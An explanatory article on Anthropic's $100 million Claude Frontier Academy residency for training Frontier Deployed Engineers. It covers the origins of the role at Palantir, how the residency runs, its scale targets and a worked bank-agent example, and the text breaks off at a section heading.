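# Claude Frontier Academy: Anthropic's $100 million programme to train engineers who put AI to work in companies

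## What Anthropic announced in October 2026

The AI company Anthropic launched Claude Frontier Academy, a training programme for software engineers, on 2 October 2026. Anthropic committed $100 million and aims to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The engineers stay in their jobs at other companies. Each takes a four-day course and then spends 12 weeks leading a project that puts Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to work at their own employer. Those who pass a final assessment earn a badge with the title Frontier Deployed Engineer. Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027.

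### Anthropic, Claude and agents

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language and computer code. In *Societal Impacts*, a page about one of its research teams, Anthropic calls itself "an AI safety and research company". Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, wrote that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. When the academy launched, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and by late November Nolan described it as a $1 trillion public company.

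Anthropic's *Claude Academy*, a catalogue of free courses, covers several Claude products. People can talk to Claude to draft documents or analyse data, or use Claude Cowork to hand over whole tasks and get finished work back. Programmers use Claude Code to build and debug software. Teams can bring Claude into their shared channels with Claude Tag, and developers build Claude into their own products through the Claude Platform.

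Much of the commercial interest is in agents. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with limited human direction. A chatbot asked about an unpaid invoice replies with text, while an agent with access to the company's accounts could look up the invoice, check whether the money has arrived, write to the client and log what it did. Anthropic uses agents heavily itself. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They studied Anthropic because it is at the frontier of adoption, so these figures don't indicate how much an ordinary bank or manufacturer uses agents.

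A system is in production when people use it every day for real work. Before that, it is a trial or a demonstration, which can run on sample data. Moving it into production requires, among other things, building on the company's own data and passing its security reviews. The academy's engineers will learn to do both, according to *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026).

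The academy's engineers come from customers, which use Claude in their own businesses, and from partners, usually consultancies, which help other companies adopt it. In early 2026, more than 500 customers were each spending on Anthropic's products at an annualised rate of over $1 million, according to CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push*. When Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026, Steve Corfield, its global head of business development and partnerships, described the partners' job as helping large companies get "from proof of concept to full-scale production", according to Northeast Herald's *anthropic launches 100m claude partner network to accelerate enterprise ai adoption*. Anthropic committed $100 million to the network, much of it to go directly to partners for training, sales support and marketing. This is separate from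 the $100 million for the academy.

### The terms of the announcement

Anthropic announced the programme in *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), published on 2 October. It "aims to train 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers" by the end of 2027 and is putting $100 million towards that goal. The name is Anthropic's variation on "forward deployed engineer", an older job title for a software engineer who works inside a customer's organisation to build and install systems there.

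Anthropic named eight employers with engineers in the first cohorts and said there were others. Five are consultancies (Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey), two are banks (Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Morgan Stanley), and one is the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Millward's list omits McKinsey, but Anthropic's includes it. All eight are very large, but Shambhavi, Anthropic's head of go-to-market strategy and operations for partnerships, told Millward that the training is for consultancies of various sizes, including boutiques.

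The cohorts are in San Francisco, New York and London. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers* that employers must nominate the engineers, and that each nominee must arrive with a named Claude project to lead. A company that wants places first asks its Anthropic account team whether it is eligible. Anthropic calls the present stage "early access".

Anthropic's sentence about its target uses the word "train" but does not specify whether an engineer counts after the four-day course, after the 12 weeks, or only after earning the badge. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers*, gave the figure as "more than 10,000". Kanchwala wrote that the company aims to certify 10,000, which would be a stronger commitment, since an engineer can complete all the training and still fail the last assessment.

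If engineers count only once they finish the 12 weeks, the last group has to start by early October 2027. Anthropic would then have about a year to enrol everyone, and would need to average roughly 190 new engineers a week even if nobody dropped out. For comparison, about 4,000 people have completed Basecamp, an existing Anthropic course that Millward describes as an immersive programme built on the curriculum of the company's own applied AI staff.

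Anthropic's executives also did not explain where the number came from. In *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*, Millward (2026) asked Corfield about it directly, and he gave no calculation. He said few people have both technical and business understanding, and that he worried about other companies' announcements of training on a far larger scale because it was unclear what they were doing.

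### What the $100 million is for

Press accounts differ on what the $100 million is for. Kelly linked the money to the academy as a whole, and Kanchwala called the academy "a $100 million initiative". Millward's news story said the money was going into the residency, which comprises the four-day course and the 12 weeks of project work. In the interview with Millward, Corfield said, "We're putting $100 million into the frontier residency."

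Anthropic's text supports the narrower reading, though it does not use Corfield's words. The headline describes a $100 million investment "to train 10,000 engineers", and the opening paragraph also ties the commitment to those 10,000. The residency is the programme that trains them. On that reading, the commitment comes to $10,000 per engineer if Anthropic spends all of it and meets its target. If the money also had to pay for online courses and examinations for everyone else who uses Claude, less would be left for each of the 10,000.

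### The reason Anthropic gives

Anthropic presents the academy as an answer to a shortage of skilled people. It wrote that every large company is trying to bring in AI, but that those who can make it work inside a real business "have become the hardest talent to find". It added that in the companies it works with, a small group of highly skilled people accounts for an outsized share of what AI delivers. This helps explain why the programme would train a limited number of engineers intensively and leave the rest of the staff to online courses.

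Corfield similarly told Millward that the skills gap is "a market problem" rather than one belonging to partners or customers. IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026) reports in Chinese on his interview with *Business Insider*, in which he argued that a lack of skill, rather than unwillingness, holds companies back from using Claude.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. It earns more when companies use Claude more, and an engineer who has spent 12 weeks building on Claude is likely to keep building on it. IT之家 also made this connection, noting that Anthropic was preparing a very large share offering and that the training would familiarise more firms with its products and increase the use of Claude. The shortage may still be real, but Anthropic's experience with its own customers is not enough to establish it.

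### The academy and its first programme

The academy is much larger than the residency, though most of the coverage treats them as the same thing. Corfield described the academy to Millward as "the home for how the world will learn to work with Claude". Most of what it contains existed before October.

The widest part is a set of free online courses called Claude Academy, a name easily confused with Claude Frontier Academy. *Claude Academy is live* (Vonk, 2026) dates the announcement of Claude Academy to 20 August 2026. A day later, Vonk counted 19 courses and 32 short tutorials reachable from the main pages, and could read the material without an account. By the October announcement, Anthropic was reporting 27 courses, 426 lessons and about 8 million visitors. Some courses teach Anthropic's products, while others cover general AI topics, such as what language models can and cannot do.

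People earn Claude certifications by passing exams. By 2 October, Anthropic had issued more than 175,000 of them to professionals at 46,000 companies, up from about 85,000 at nearly 2,000 partner companies in August. The August company count covered only partners, and the October count probably includes other kinds of firm, since the number of companies rose more than twentyfold while the number of certifications only roughly doubled. Corfield said Anthropic was deliberately making its exams hard because it wants to be "the gold standard for AI skilling".

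Beyond the examinations, the academy offers what Corfield calls hands-on expert programmes. The residency is the first new programme Anthropic is launching under the academy's name. Unlike the courses and certifications, it requires a piece of real work at the engineer's own employer. Anthropic expects to extend the academy later to non-engineers, including executives and knowledge workers. Millward reported this plan without dates.

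The names of two other Anthropic programmes could cause confusion. The Anthropic Residency is a paid research placement of six weeks to six months, in which established scientists and engineers work with Anthropic's researchers on making AI safe. It took applications until 22 November 2026 and has no connection with the 12 weeks of project work described here. Claude Corps is also separate, with an initial commitment of $150 million. Anthropic's *Claude Corps* describes the programme as a way to spread the benefits of AI and to invest in workers who bear the disruption. Anthropic's partners in that programme include CodePath, an education nonprofit.

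### Developments since the launch

The most recent substantial news is from 13 October, less than two weeks after the announcement. IT之家 reported that day that the first classes had started in New York and San Francisco, and that the participants included engineers from Accenture, Bain and Novo Nordisk. The article does not mention London, so it is unclear whether classes had started there too.

Anthropic was also still refining how it assesses engineers when the first ones started. Shambhavi said the assessment would centre on what a good Frontier Deployed Engineer looks like, and would cover communication, problem-solving and programming. Anthropic had time to finish this work, since the last assessment comes only after the 12 weeks.

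Anthropic does not appear to have announced more cohorts, cities or employers, or any change to the terms, by early December 2026. It has not published how many engineers have started, so no one outside the company can yet measure progress towards the 10,000. An engineer who began project work on 12 October would finish the 12 weeks on 4 January 2027, which fits the date Anthropic has given for the first badges.

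## What a forward deployed engineer does

Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), a careers guide, describes the role as "half engineer, half consultant, full owner". A forward deployed engineer works among the customer's staff, writes the code they will use every day, helps decide what that code should do, and answers for the result. Many technical jobs include one or two of these duties. Much of the argument about the job title concerns people who hold it without doing all four.

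### The parts of the job

The time engineers spend with customers varies. In *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, Orosz (2025) found in job adverts that Palantir, the data software company where the role began, expected engineers to spend about 25% of their time on site. Commure, a healthcare AI company, estimated up to 50%. The site may not be an office. Anjor Kanekar, who did the job at Palantir for seven years, told Orosz he had worked on Airbus's final assembly line and that some colleagues worked in places cut off from outside networks.

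钛媒体's *大规模裁员潮下的AI金饭碗FDE* describes a new recruit whose interviewers had asked about designing AI agents. On his first day he went to a factory, wrote down each machine's nickname and stuck QR codes on the equipment to mark its location. A system for that factory would presumably need the nicknames because workers would use them when asking it about a machine.

LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) cites an OpenAI job description that requires up to 50% travel. Piotr Kraus, who was a forward deployed engineer at Palantir and often worked in remote places, told LeadDev that constant travel leads to burnout much earlier than in other roles.

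The engineers write software for real use. A Palantir job listing quoted in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) compares the duties to those of a start-up's chief technology officer. They include handling very large data sets, "coding a custom web app" and talking to the customer's executives. Salesforce's *Today’s Hottest Role* gives a smaller example. A booking platform was piloting its first AI agent, which sometimes failed to answer users' questions. The library of data it relied on had a fault, and updates to the platform's help articles were not reaching the agent. Salesforce offered a team of forward deployed engineers to connect the data properly. Salesforce is advertising its own service, but a demonstration on tidy sample data would probably have hidden this kind of fault.

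Customers often ask for the wrong thing, so the engineer also helps to decide what to build. Kraus said that when a client names a solution, a good forward deployed engineer checks whether it would solve the problem and argues for something else if the evidence supports it. One way to check is to show people rough versions. A third-party summary, *Nabeel Qureshi on Palantir and Forward Deployed Engineering*, gives the former Palantir engineer's account of the working week. The engineer arrives on Monday, holds meetings and builds something that night. On Tuesday someone who works for the customer tries it. The engineer revises it overnight, shows it again on Wednesday and flies home on Thursday. The summary gives a figure of four or five rounds of revision a week, though the timetable seems to have room for only two or three.

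A forward deployed engineer is responsible for the result as well as for working software. If an agent sends every payment reminder on time but clients pay no sooner, the engineer still has work to do, even though someone hired only to deliver the agent would be finished. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* contrasts this responsibility for results with selling software subscriptions or billable hours. Fourth Age is a consultancy that works with Palantir's customers and calls its own consultants forward deployed engineers.

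### How Palantir came to work this way

Palantir sells software that brings together an organisation's scattered data, and its customers include government agencies, armed forces and large companies. According to *The Difference Between a Forward Deployed Engineer and a Consultant*, its founders wanted intelligence agencies as their first customers but knew nobody who worked in one. They therefore had little idea what such users needed.

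Accounts differ on when the title appeared. Fourth Age dates it to about two decades ago, when Palantir was new. Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, dates it to 2011. He writes that Palantir gave the title to its solutions and integration engineers, who usually have low status in a software company, and also called them Deltas, like the US Army's Delta Force. The term "forward deployed" was partly literal, because early employees often worked at forward operating bases and on ships, according to Fourth Age.

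Orosz reported that Palantir had more Deltas than other software engineers until 2016, and LeadDev later repeated this with the word "reportedly". That would be unusual for a software company. Most write a product once and sell it to many customers, so they need far more people to build it than to install it.

Palantir's customers were harder to serve that way. In a talk about the company's early years, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Meurer compared its software without data to a cinema with no films. By about 2012 the software was built, but a customer's data was still spread across 20 places. Forward deployed engineers had to connect these sources and learn what the records meant to the people who kept them. A developer at headquarters could not have worked that out from the files alone, because two departments can use the same label for different things. Engineers also had to go to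 the customer's site when the data was not allowed to leave it.

Forward deployed engineers sometimes had no finished product to install. Ganesh (2026) recalled in *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Kepler* that this was the starting problem at Palantir around 2013, and described how engineers turned one customer's difficulties into products that others could use.

This reuse can make the method profitable. If engineers wrote everything afresh for each customer, costs would rise as fast as sales. Fourth Age says that Palantir's engineers report gaps in the software to the product team instead of only working around them, so later customers get the improvement too. It adds that Palantir has kept its headcount steady while gaining customers, though Fourth Age earns its living from Palantir's software and so has reason to praise the model. In the talk *Forward Deployed Engineering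 101*, Bai (2026), a member of Anthropic's applied AI team, made a similar point about cost, saying that the work depends on shared building blocks and a clear boundary between customer work and product development. Even then, the work is expensive, and according to the summary of Qureshi's account, it makes economic sense only for contracts worth many millions.

Companies buying AI today have a problem like the one Palantir's early customers had. Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology careers site Dice, told Fore that connecting a model to a company's data, systems and ways of working can be a big obstacle. Even an excellent model may have no information about how a particular company handles a late delivery.

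### How the job differs from its neighbours

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The wholesaler keeps payment records in one system and client details in another, and only two clerks know which clients have an informal agreement to pay late.

A sales engineer works for the AI supplier and helps win the contract. She would build a demonstration on sample invoices, answer the wholesaler's technical questions and move on to the next prospect once the wholesaler signed. A solutions architect would design the system, deciding which records the agent can read and whether it may write to clients without a clerk's approval, but would leave most of the building to others. A management consultant would interview the finance department, estimate the cost of late payments and recommend a better way to collect debts. An in-house developer would build the agent and stay to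 maintain it, but would often start from a request the finance department had already written.

A forward deployed engineer would sit with the clerks first. She might find that many clients pay late because their invoices have the wrong order numbers, so more reminders would only annoy them. She would then build an agent that checks the numbers before an invoice goes out, connect it to both systems, and stay until the clerks were using it and payments were arriving sooner. If the supplier's software could not connect to the wholesaler's accounts, she would press the supplier's product team to fix that.

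In practice, the jobs overlap more than this. Aaron Zelinger, another former Palantir engineer, insisted in IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* that these engineers are not consultants, customer support or solutions engineers. Yet Orosz found that at the finance software company Ramp they help close sales, as sales engineers do, while Lindy, which makes software for managing agents, wants them to act as a customer's technical consultant. He concluded that every company has its own version of the role. The clearest difference he found between them and solutions engineers is that employers usually expect forward deployed engineers to contribute more to the core product.

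### Anthropic's version of the role

In its name for the job, Anthropic replaces "forward" with "frontier", the AI industry's usual term for the most advanced models. IT之家 commented that the job is essentially the same under either name, requiring both deep technical knowledge of AI and the authority to set up new ways of working inside a company. Anthropic still uses the ordinary name when it hires, as in an advert for a "Forward Deployed Engineer" on its applied AI team, who would work directly with its most strategic customers and build applications on its models. Anthropic wants to train people at other companies to the same standard as its own engineers, so the new name isn't intended to mark a lower grade.

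In the interview that IT之家 reported, Shambhavi listed four qualities of a good Frontier Deployed Engineer: familiarity with agents, problem-solving skill, good communication, and experience as a strong engineer. She particularly emphasized communication, because a company that rebuilds a whole process around agents needs someone who can handle the people involved. Corfield added curiosity, but gave a weaker argument for it, saying that everyone at Anthropic talks about it.

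The list is fairly conventional. Deepak Anchala, chief executive of the software company Adopt AI, told IT Brew in 2025 that he looked for people who understood AI tools, were "very inquisitive", communicated well and had decent technical skills. Anthropic does not expect nominees to arrive with all five qualities. Millward reported that they need some experience building with language models but need not have built an agent, so the training presumably has to teach much of that skill. Corfield told Millward that technical and business understanding are both prerequisites.

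None of the five qualities has anything to do with working at somebody else's company. That omission makes sense given whom Anthropic is training.

### A resident at Accenture and a resident at Novo Nordisk

Anthropic calls engineers residents once they have passed a test on the fourth day of the course. Ram Ramalingam, who leads software and platform engineering at Accenture, said in a statement to Millward that its forward deployed engineers work "inside client workflows" as part of mixed teams. The normal job of a resident from Accenture can include all four parts, but her tie to the product is weaker than a Palantir engineer's. Accenture does not make Claude, so if she finds a gap in it, she can tell the Anthropic engineers who support her cohort, but she has no colleagues who can rewrite it.

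The resident from the drug maker Novo Nordisk builds a vendor's product into her own employer's systems. She would therefore not meet the definition in *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026), which requires the engineer to work with a customer and build a vendor's product into that customer's systems.

Anthropic's case for including her is that she already knows things an outsider would have to learn. Corfield said of a customer's own employees, "They know the systems. They know the data." Palantir sent engineers into the field because it lacked this knowledge. But an employee of a large company has only part of it. A developer in a drug maker's technology department, for example, may never have watched the factory staff or the clinical trial teams at work.

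An engineer working within her own company can still be called "deployed" if the word describes how she works rather than where. She would leave her department, sit with the people who will use the system, change the plan when it turns out to be wrong, and be responsible for whether their work improves. If she instead takes a written request and returns finished code, she is an in-house developer who knows Claude well. Anthropic's rules only partly settle which role she will have. Each nominee has to lead a project, which suggests responsibility, but the project must be named before she arrives, so someone else may already have decided what to build.

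She also sees the software at work in only one organisation, while Fourth Age argues that forward deployed engineers improve by seeing the same software in many. But she avoids most of the travel, and she is still there when the system breaks a year later. Her employer also has less reason to worry about its secrets. Giancarlo Hirsch, a technology recruiter, told LeadDev that outside engineers could end up knowing everything about a company's "secret sauce". He and Chris Slovak of the AI company Unframe both expect companies to bring the role in-house.

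### The dispute over the title

Kraus, who now advises companies on the role, told LeadDev that it is "definitely real" but that many organisations give the title to "anybody who's customer-facing and a little bit technical". Ted Mabrey, Palantir's global head of commercial, wrote that technology companies were largely failing to copy the model and that every imitation he had seen was "a half measure". Both men benefit commercially if customers believe that real forward deployed engineering is rare.

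Some people with less to gain support their complaint. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, wrote in May that the latest version of the role looks like that of a consultant or solutions architect. PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting and consulting firm, advertised more of these jobs between 2010 and 2025 than any company except Palantir, according to figures in IT Brew. McKinsey, which has engineers in the academy's first cohorts, concedes in its own explainer that the line between the role and that of a traditional consultant is blurry, and one of its leaders thinks the two are merging (Neely, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*).

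Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* says that forward deployed engineering once looked like consulting under a better name, before four technology suppliers committed roughly $9 billion to it between May and July 2026. That spending is good evidence that suppliers expect customers to want engineers on site, but it doesn't show whether those engineers will do the whole job.

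Hollands offers a better answer, which is that Palantir itself, if his history is right, began by giving a new title to people who already worked there. He thinks the title succeeded because these employees mattered a great deal to customers while the industry treated them as replaceable, and a grander title can help bring about the change it describes. So even if a title is used loosely at first, the work may still change.

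The most useful reply for Anthropic came from a Palantir engineer with 14 years in the role. In *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a thread on the company's public forum, Denis asked whether the title was more than a brand name. The engineer answered that what counts is the verb, forward deployed engineering, by which the whole company learns from its customers and keeps rebuilding its product. The engineer disliked the rebranding of sales engineers and consultants as much as Mabrey did, but said the most exciting teams were those that Palantir's customers were setting up for themselves. Those teams combined engineering skill with responsibility for outcomes and access to the people who run the business. By that standard, working at a client's site is neither necessary nor sufficient, so the Novo Nordisk resident can qualify without ever visiting a client.

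Another participant in the thread, who does not work at Palantir, called the role a learnable skill but doubted that any course could teach it. He wrote that people grow into it from software, data or consulting jobs, and that "you can't bootcamp it". That objection could apply to four days of classes alone, but Anthropic also includes 12 weeks of project work to try to give engineers some of the missing experience.

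## How the residency works, from nomination to badge

### Nomination and selection

Millward reported that Anthropic wants employers to nominate senior software engineers who do hands-on work, which would exclude managers who no longer write code. IT之家 wrote that companies make the nominations, but also that engineers had begun submitting applications, so engineers probably apply after their employers nominate them.

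Anthropic then interviews the nominees and chooses among them. Its criteria include a grasp of engineering fundamentals, good communication, experience of building with language models, and experience of helping other people adopt AI. Millward did not name the others. Programmers aren't usually asked for experience of helping others adopt AI, but it suits this job because even a well-built agent is of little use if the engineer's colleagues ignore it.

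Nominees need not have built an agent. An engineer might qualify by having used a language model to summarise customer emails, without ever letting it act through other software. This makes many more people eligible, because agents are new and few senior engineers can have worked on them for long. It also leaves Anthropic only a few days to teach the engineers about agents before testing them.

Anthropic has given more detail about selection for a separate year-long fellowship, which is open to people who have never written code. Applicants fill in a short form, take two Anthropic courses and answer two questions, according to the company's *Prospective Fellows*. Those who get further do a take-home assessment. Anthropic has not published a similar outline of the residency interviews.

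Explaining the need for a named project, Shambhavi told Millward that people had consistently said, while Anthropic was building the programme, that applying Claude to their own work "is what makes this real". The requirement also makes the employer choose a project before it gives up a senior engineer for four days. The project may still not be ready, however. If the engineer needs permission to use the data, she could lose several of her 12 weeks waiting for it.

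### Three days of practice and a test

The course begins with three days of in-person classes taught by Anthropic engineers and licensed instructors. Millward did not explain who licenses the instructors. Presumably Anthropic authorises people from outside the company to teach its material, which would let it run more classes than its own staff could teach.

Participants work through simulated company projects in which they choose a use for Claude, take the project through a security review and hand it over, according to IT之家's *Anthropic拟斥资1亿美元培训万名工程师，破解企业AI落地“人才荒”* (2026). In a real company, any of these steps can take weeks because the people who have to agree to them are busy with other things. A simulation lets engineers practise the whole sequence before they have to manage it at work. It is probably easier than a real project, though, since its designers know where the problems are.

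On the fourth day, each participant completes a graded practical on a new scenario. If the earlier exercises concerned a bank's complaints, the test might concern a manufacturer's warranty claims, so memorising the earlier steps would not be enough. Ramalingam, the Accenture executive, said the programme assesses engineers on a simulated deployment and not on "siloed technical skills". An engineer could therefore lose marks for giving an agent access to records it does not need, even if her code runs perfectly. She takes the test the day after the teaching ends, so it cannot measure how much she will remember a month later, or how she will cope when a head of department refuses to cooperate.

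Engineers who pass become a "Claude FDE Resident", according to Millward. The name "Claude Resident Engineer" is also used, but Millward's version is more likely to be the official one because it follows the programme's own title, the Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency. The status is a much smaller achievement than the badge, because it requires passing one practical test after three days of teaching.

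IT之家 wrote that engineers who pass the test go on to the 12 weeks, though Millward's description could suggest that everyone who sits it becomes a resident. Anthropic has not said whether those who fail can try again. An employer whose engineer fails could presumably still have them lead its Claude project without Anthropic's mentors.

### Twelve weeks at work

The resident returns to her employer to take her project from an idea to agents running in production. The project has to pass the company's real security review, and this time the reviewers can reject it.

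Anthropic helps her during these weeks, though it is unclear how much. IT之家 described continuing guidance from Anthropic mentors. Millward described the support as "cohort-based", which may mean that a group of residents shares the same engineers and perhaps the same meetings. Anthropic promises each participant in its unrelated Anthropic Residency for researchers a mentor and regular one-to-one guidance.

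Shared support should work well for problems many residents have, such as an agent that keeps choosing the wrong tool. It would help less when a finance department refuses to release its records. An Anthropic engineer on a group call could suggest ways to approach the department, but the resident would have to do the persuading. She also might not want to discuss her employer's internal disputes in front of people from other companies.

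It is also unclear whether residents work on their projects full time. Twelve weeks is 60 working days for an engineer whose employer frees her full time, but 24 for one who can spare two days a week. Senior engineers usually have other systems to look after, so two residents with the same badge could have had very different amounts of practice.

The final assessment for the badge comes after the 12 weeks. "This isn't just do the test and you're an FDE," Corfield told Millward. Anthropic was still changing its assessments in mid-October, and IT之家 described the changes as covering the whole programme, so they may also affect the practical on the fourth day. If so, Anthropic may mark later cohorts by somewhat different standards from the first.

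Anthropic's hardest decision may be how much a project's outcome should count towards the badge. Suppose a resident builds a system that works well, but her company's lawyers take three months to approve it. If Anthropic requires the system to be in production, she fails because of a delay she could not control. If it assesses only how she worked, it could give a badge to someone whose system nobody uses, even though a forward deployed engineer is supposed to be responsible for the result. Anthropic has not published a marking scheme that settles this or said who does the marking.

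### The comparison with medical training

Anthropic borrowed the word "residency" from medicine, where it means the years a newly qualified doctor spends working in a hospital under supervision. Millward reported that, as in medicine, the academy's residents learn from practitioners, practise on realistic cases and receive credentials after passing assessments.

Medical students often practise on mannequins or actors before they treat patients, and the academy's engineers likewise work on simulated companies before real ones. In both cases, the trainee then does useful work for an employer while learning. This is a sensible way to teach a skill that depends on judgement, and clearly better than a course that ends with a multiple-choice exam.

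The most obvious difference between the academy's programme and a medical residency is length. In the United States, a medical residency lasts at least three years and follows four years of medical school. Ryan Dinnen, a second-year radiology resident profiled by Campbell (2026) in *New Perspectives*, had already been a resident for at least four times as long as the academy's whole programme lasts. The academy's resident leads one project, while a doctor sees many patients during residency, including some with the same illness, and so learns which features of a case are typical.

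Anthropic could fairly reply that its residents are senior engineers with years of experience, adding one skill to a profession they already practise. A closer medical parallel might be a qualified surgeon learning to operate with a new robot. She typically takes a course from the manufacturer, then performs her first operations with an experienced colleague watching. Twelve weeks looks much more reasonable by that comparison. But even if the manufacturer has certified her, the hospital decides whether she may use the robot on its patients.

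Medicine keeps these roles apart more generally. Hospitals train residents, state boards license doctors, and bodies such as the American Board of Radiology, which published Dinnen's profile, certify specialists. None of them is in the business of selling scanners. Anthropic, by contrast, chooses the academy's participants, designs the course, supplies the mentors, awards the badge and sells Claude. Doctors need a licence to treat patients, but an engineer can build agents on Claude without the badge if her employer agrees.

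Supervision is also weaker at the academy than in a hospital, where a senior doctor can examine the patient and overrule the resident. An Anthropic engineer may never see the system a resident is building, since a bank or drug maker has good reasons to keep outsiders away from its data. The engineer might have to rely on the resident's description of the system, and has no authority over the resident's employer.

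Finally, doctors have a legal duty to their patients, who can sue them, and a licensing board can end a doctor's career. Corfield told Millward that Anthropic has "a duty of care" to make sure there are plenty of these engineers, but Anthropic took on that responsibility itself, and no patient or regulator can enforce it. If a resident's agent wrongly rejects someone's insurance claim, that person may have a case against the insurer, but the residency gives the engineer no professional duty towards them. The worst Anthropic could do to the engineer is withhold or withdraw the badge.

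### The pace needed to reach 10,000

The required pace depends on when Anthropic counts an engineer as trained. If the four-day course is enough, Anthropic can admit people until the end of December 2027. That is 15 months from the launch, so it would need about 670 new engineers a month.

If engineers must complete the 12 weeks, the last possible course begins on Monday 4 October 2027. Those engineers would take the practical on the Thursday, start their projects on the Friday and finish on 31 December, leaving no time for the final assessment. Anthropic would need about 830 new engineers a month.

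If only people who earn the badge count, Anthropic would have to enrol more than that, because some will fail or drop out. If four in five earn it, Anthropic would need to enrol 12,500 people, or about 1,040 a month. If three in five do, it would need to enrol nearly 1,400 a month.

Anthropic's target is most naturally read as counting engineers who earn the badge, because it is for Frontier Deployed Engineers and that title comes with the badge. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic invests $100m to train AI engineers*, read the target this way, as Kanchwala did. But at the end of 2027 Anthropic could still announce that it had trained 10,000 engineers even if many had no badge. The figure will mean little unless Anthropic also reports how many passed.

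Anthropic has not disclosed its cohort sizes, pass rates or any fee it charges employers. The table below therefore uses three assumed cohort sizes. It is based on the middle case of 10,000 starts in 12 months, split evenly among San Francisco, New York and London.

| Engineers in each cohort | Cohorts in the year | New cohorts a month | New cohorts a month in each city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 33 | 11 |
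| 50 | 200 | 17 | 5 or 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 8 | about 3 |

The teaching looks manageable. If each team of instructors taught 40 courses a year, the programme would need five teams for cohorts of 50, or ten for cohorts of 25. Smaller classes would give each engineer more attention during the simulated projects, and a company with $100 million to spend should be able to afford even ten teams, especially if it can license instructors from outside.

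Supporting the residents afterwards would take more people. If about 190 engineers start every week and each spends 12 weeks on a project, roughly 2,300 will be doing project work at a time. Giving each of them one hour of individual help a week would occupy nearly 60 Anthropic engineers full time, all with the same scarce skills that the academy is meant to teach. Group meetings would cut that number considerably, which may be why the academy organises support by cohort.

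The final assessments would add to this. If an assessor spends half a day on each resident, 190 residents a week would require 19 full-time assessors. Anthropic could use Claude for some of the marking, such as checking code, but judging how well someone communicates with a sceptical colleague is harder to automate.

Employers also have to find the engineers and the projects. The target of 10,000 residents requires 10,000 projects unless residents can share them. If the eight employers Anthropic has named split the target evenly, each would have to supply 1,250 engineers, which may be possible for a large consultancy but is hard to imagine at Novo Nordisk. If it were split among the 500 or more customers that were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year in early 2026, each would supply at most 20. That is more plausible, though a company might struggle to release 20 senior engineers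 in a single year.

Companies that have not yet begun have little time left. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic opened applications for the third cohort of its fellowship, about ten months before its August 2027 start. By early December 2026, the residency had ten months left before its last possible start date. If 500 engineers had begun by then, Anthropic would need another 950 to start each month.

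Anthropic has expanded certification quickly before. Millward reported that it had 10,000 certified consultants in June 2026, 36,000 in July and about 75,000 in August. But certification requires an exam, not four days in a classroom and 12 weeks of support. The 4,000 people who have completed Basecamp are a better guide to how many people Anthropic can train intensively. The residency would have to train two and a half times as many, in a much longer programme.

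At least one partner seems less interested in the total. Geoffroy Pajot, who leads AI partnerships at Capgemini, said his clients were asking how to solve real problems, not about "certification counts or training volume". Corfield wants a high standard too. But if Anthropic counts only badges towards its 10,000, every resident who fails will make the target harder to reach, and the company will be under pressure to lower the pass mark as the end of 2027 approaches.

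## A Claude project from first idea to handover

In its announcement, Anthropic says it wants the academy's engineers to be able to take Claude "from an idea to a system in production". Suppose a bank nominates an engineer whose project is an agent for disputed card payments. When a customer disputes a charge, the agent will gather the evidence and draft a recommendation on whether to refund her, and a clerk will make the decision. The bank and its figures are fictional, but the steps follow published engineering and security guidance.

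### Choosing the task

The engineer first works out how much time the agent could save. The bank receives 2,000 disputes a week and a clerk spends 30 minutes on each, or 1,000 hours in total. If a clerk can check the agent's draft in 12 minutes, the bank saves 600 hours a week, less the time it takes to redo bad drafts. A mistake in a dispute usually costs the price of one purchase. Mortgage applications would be a worse choice, because someone could lose a home over a mistake. Using the agent for the staff newsletter would save almost no time, though mistakes there would hardly matter.

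Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the bank refunds a customer whose shoes did arrive, it loses $80. But if it refuses to refund a customer whose card a thief used, she may be unable to pay her rent, and the bank may face a formal complaint.

An agent might not be the best solution. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the US National Security Agency, advise organisations to consider alternatives, such as scrapping a process of little value. Some bank customers dispute genuine purchases because they don't recognise the shop's legal name on their statement. The bank could prevent many of these disputes by printing the shop's trading name instead.

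The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the project's agent, because card records can show where people travel and which clinics they visit, and they stay sensitive even if a clerk makes every decision. It also rules out much else that a bank might want to build. The advice isn't binding, and a bank could reasonably decide that its safeguards are good enough, but its risk officers should make that decision rather than the engineer.

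She can practise this kind of comparison in a simulated project, where the course designers supply the figures. In a real bank, the 30-minute figure may be a guess by a manager who hasn't handled a dispute for years. Her employer also chose the project before she joined the academy, so she may have to tell a senior executive that clearer statements would do more good than an agent.

### Connecting the agent to the bank's systems

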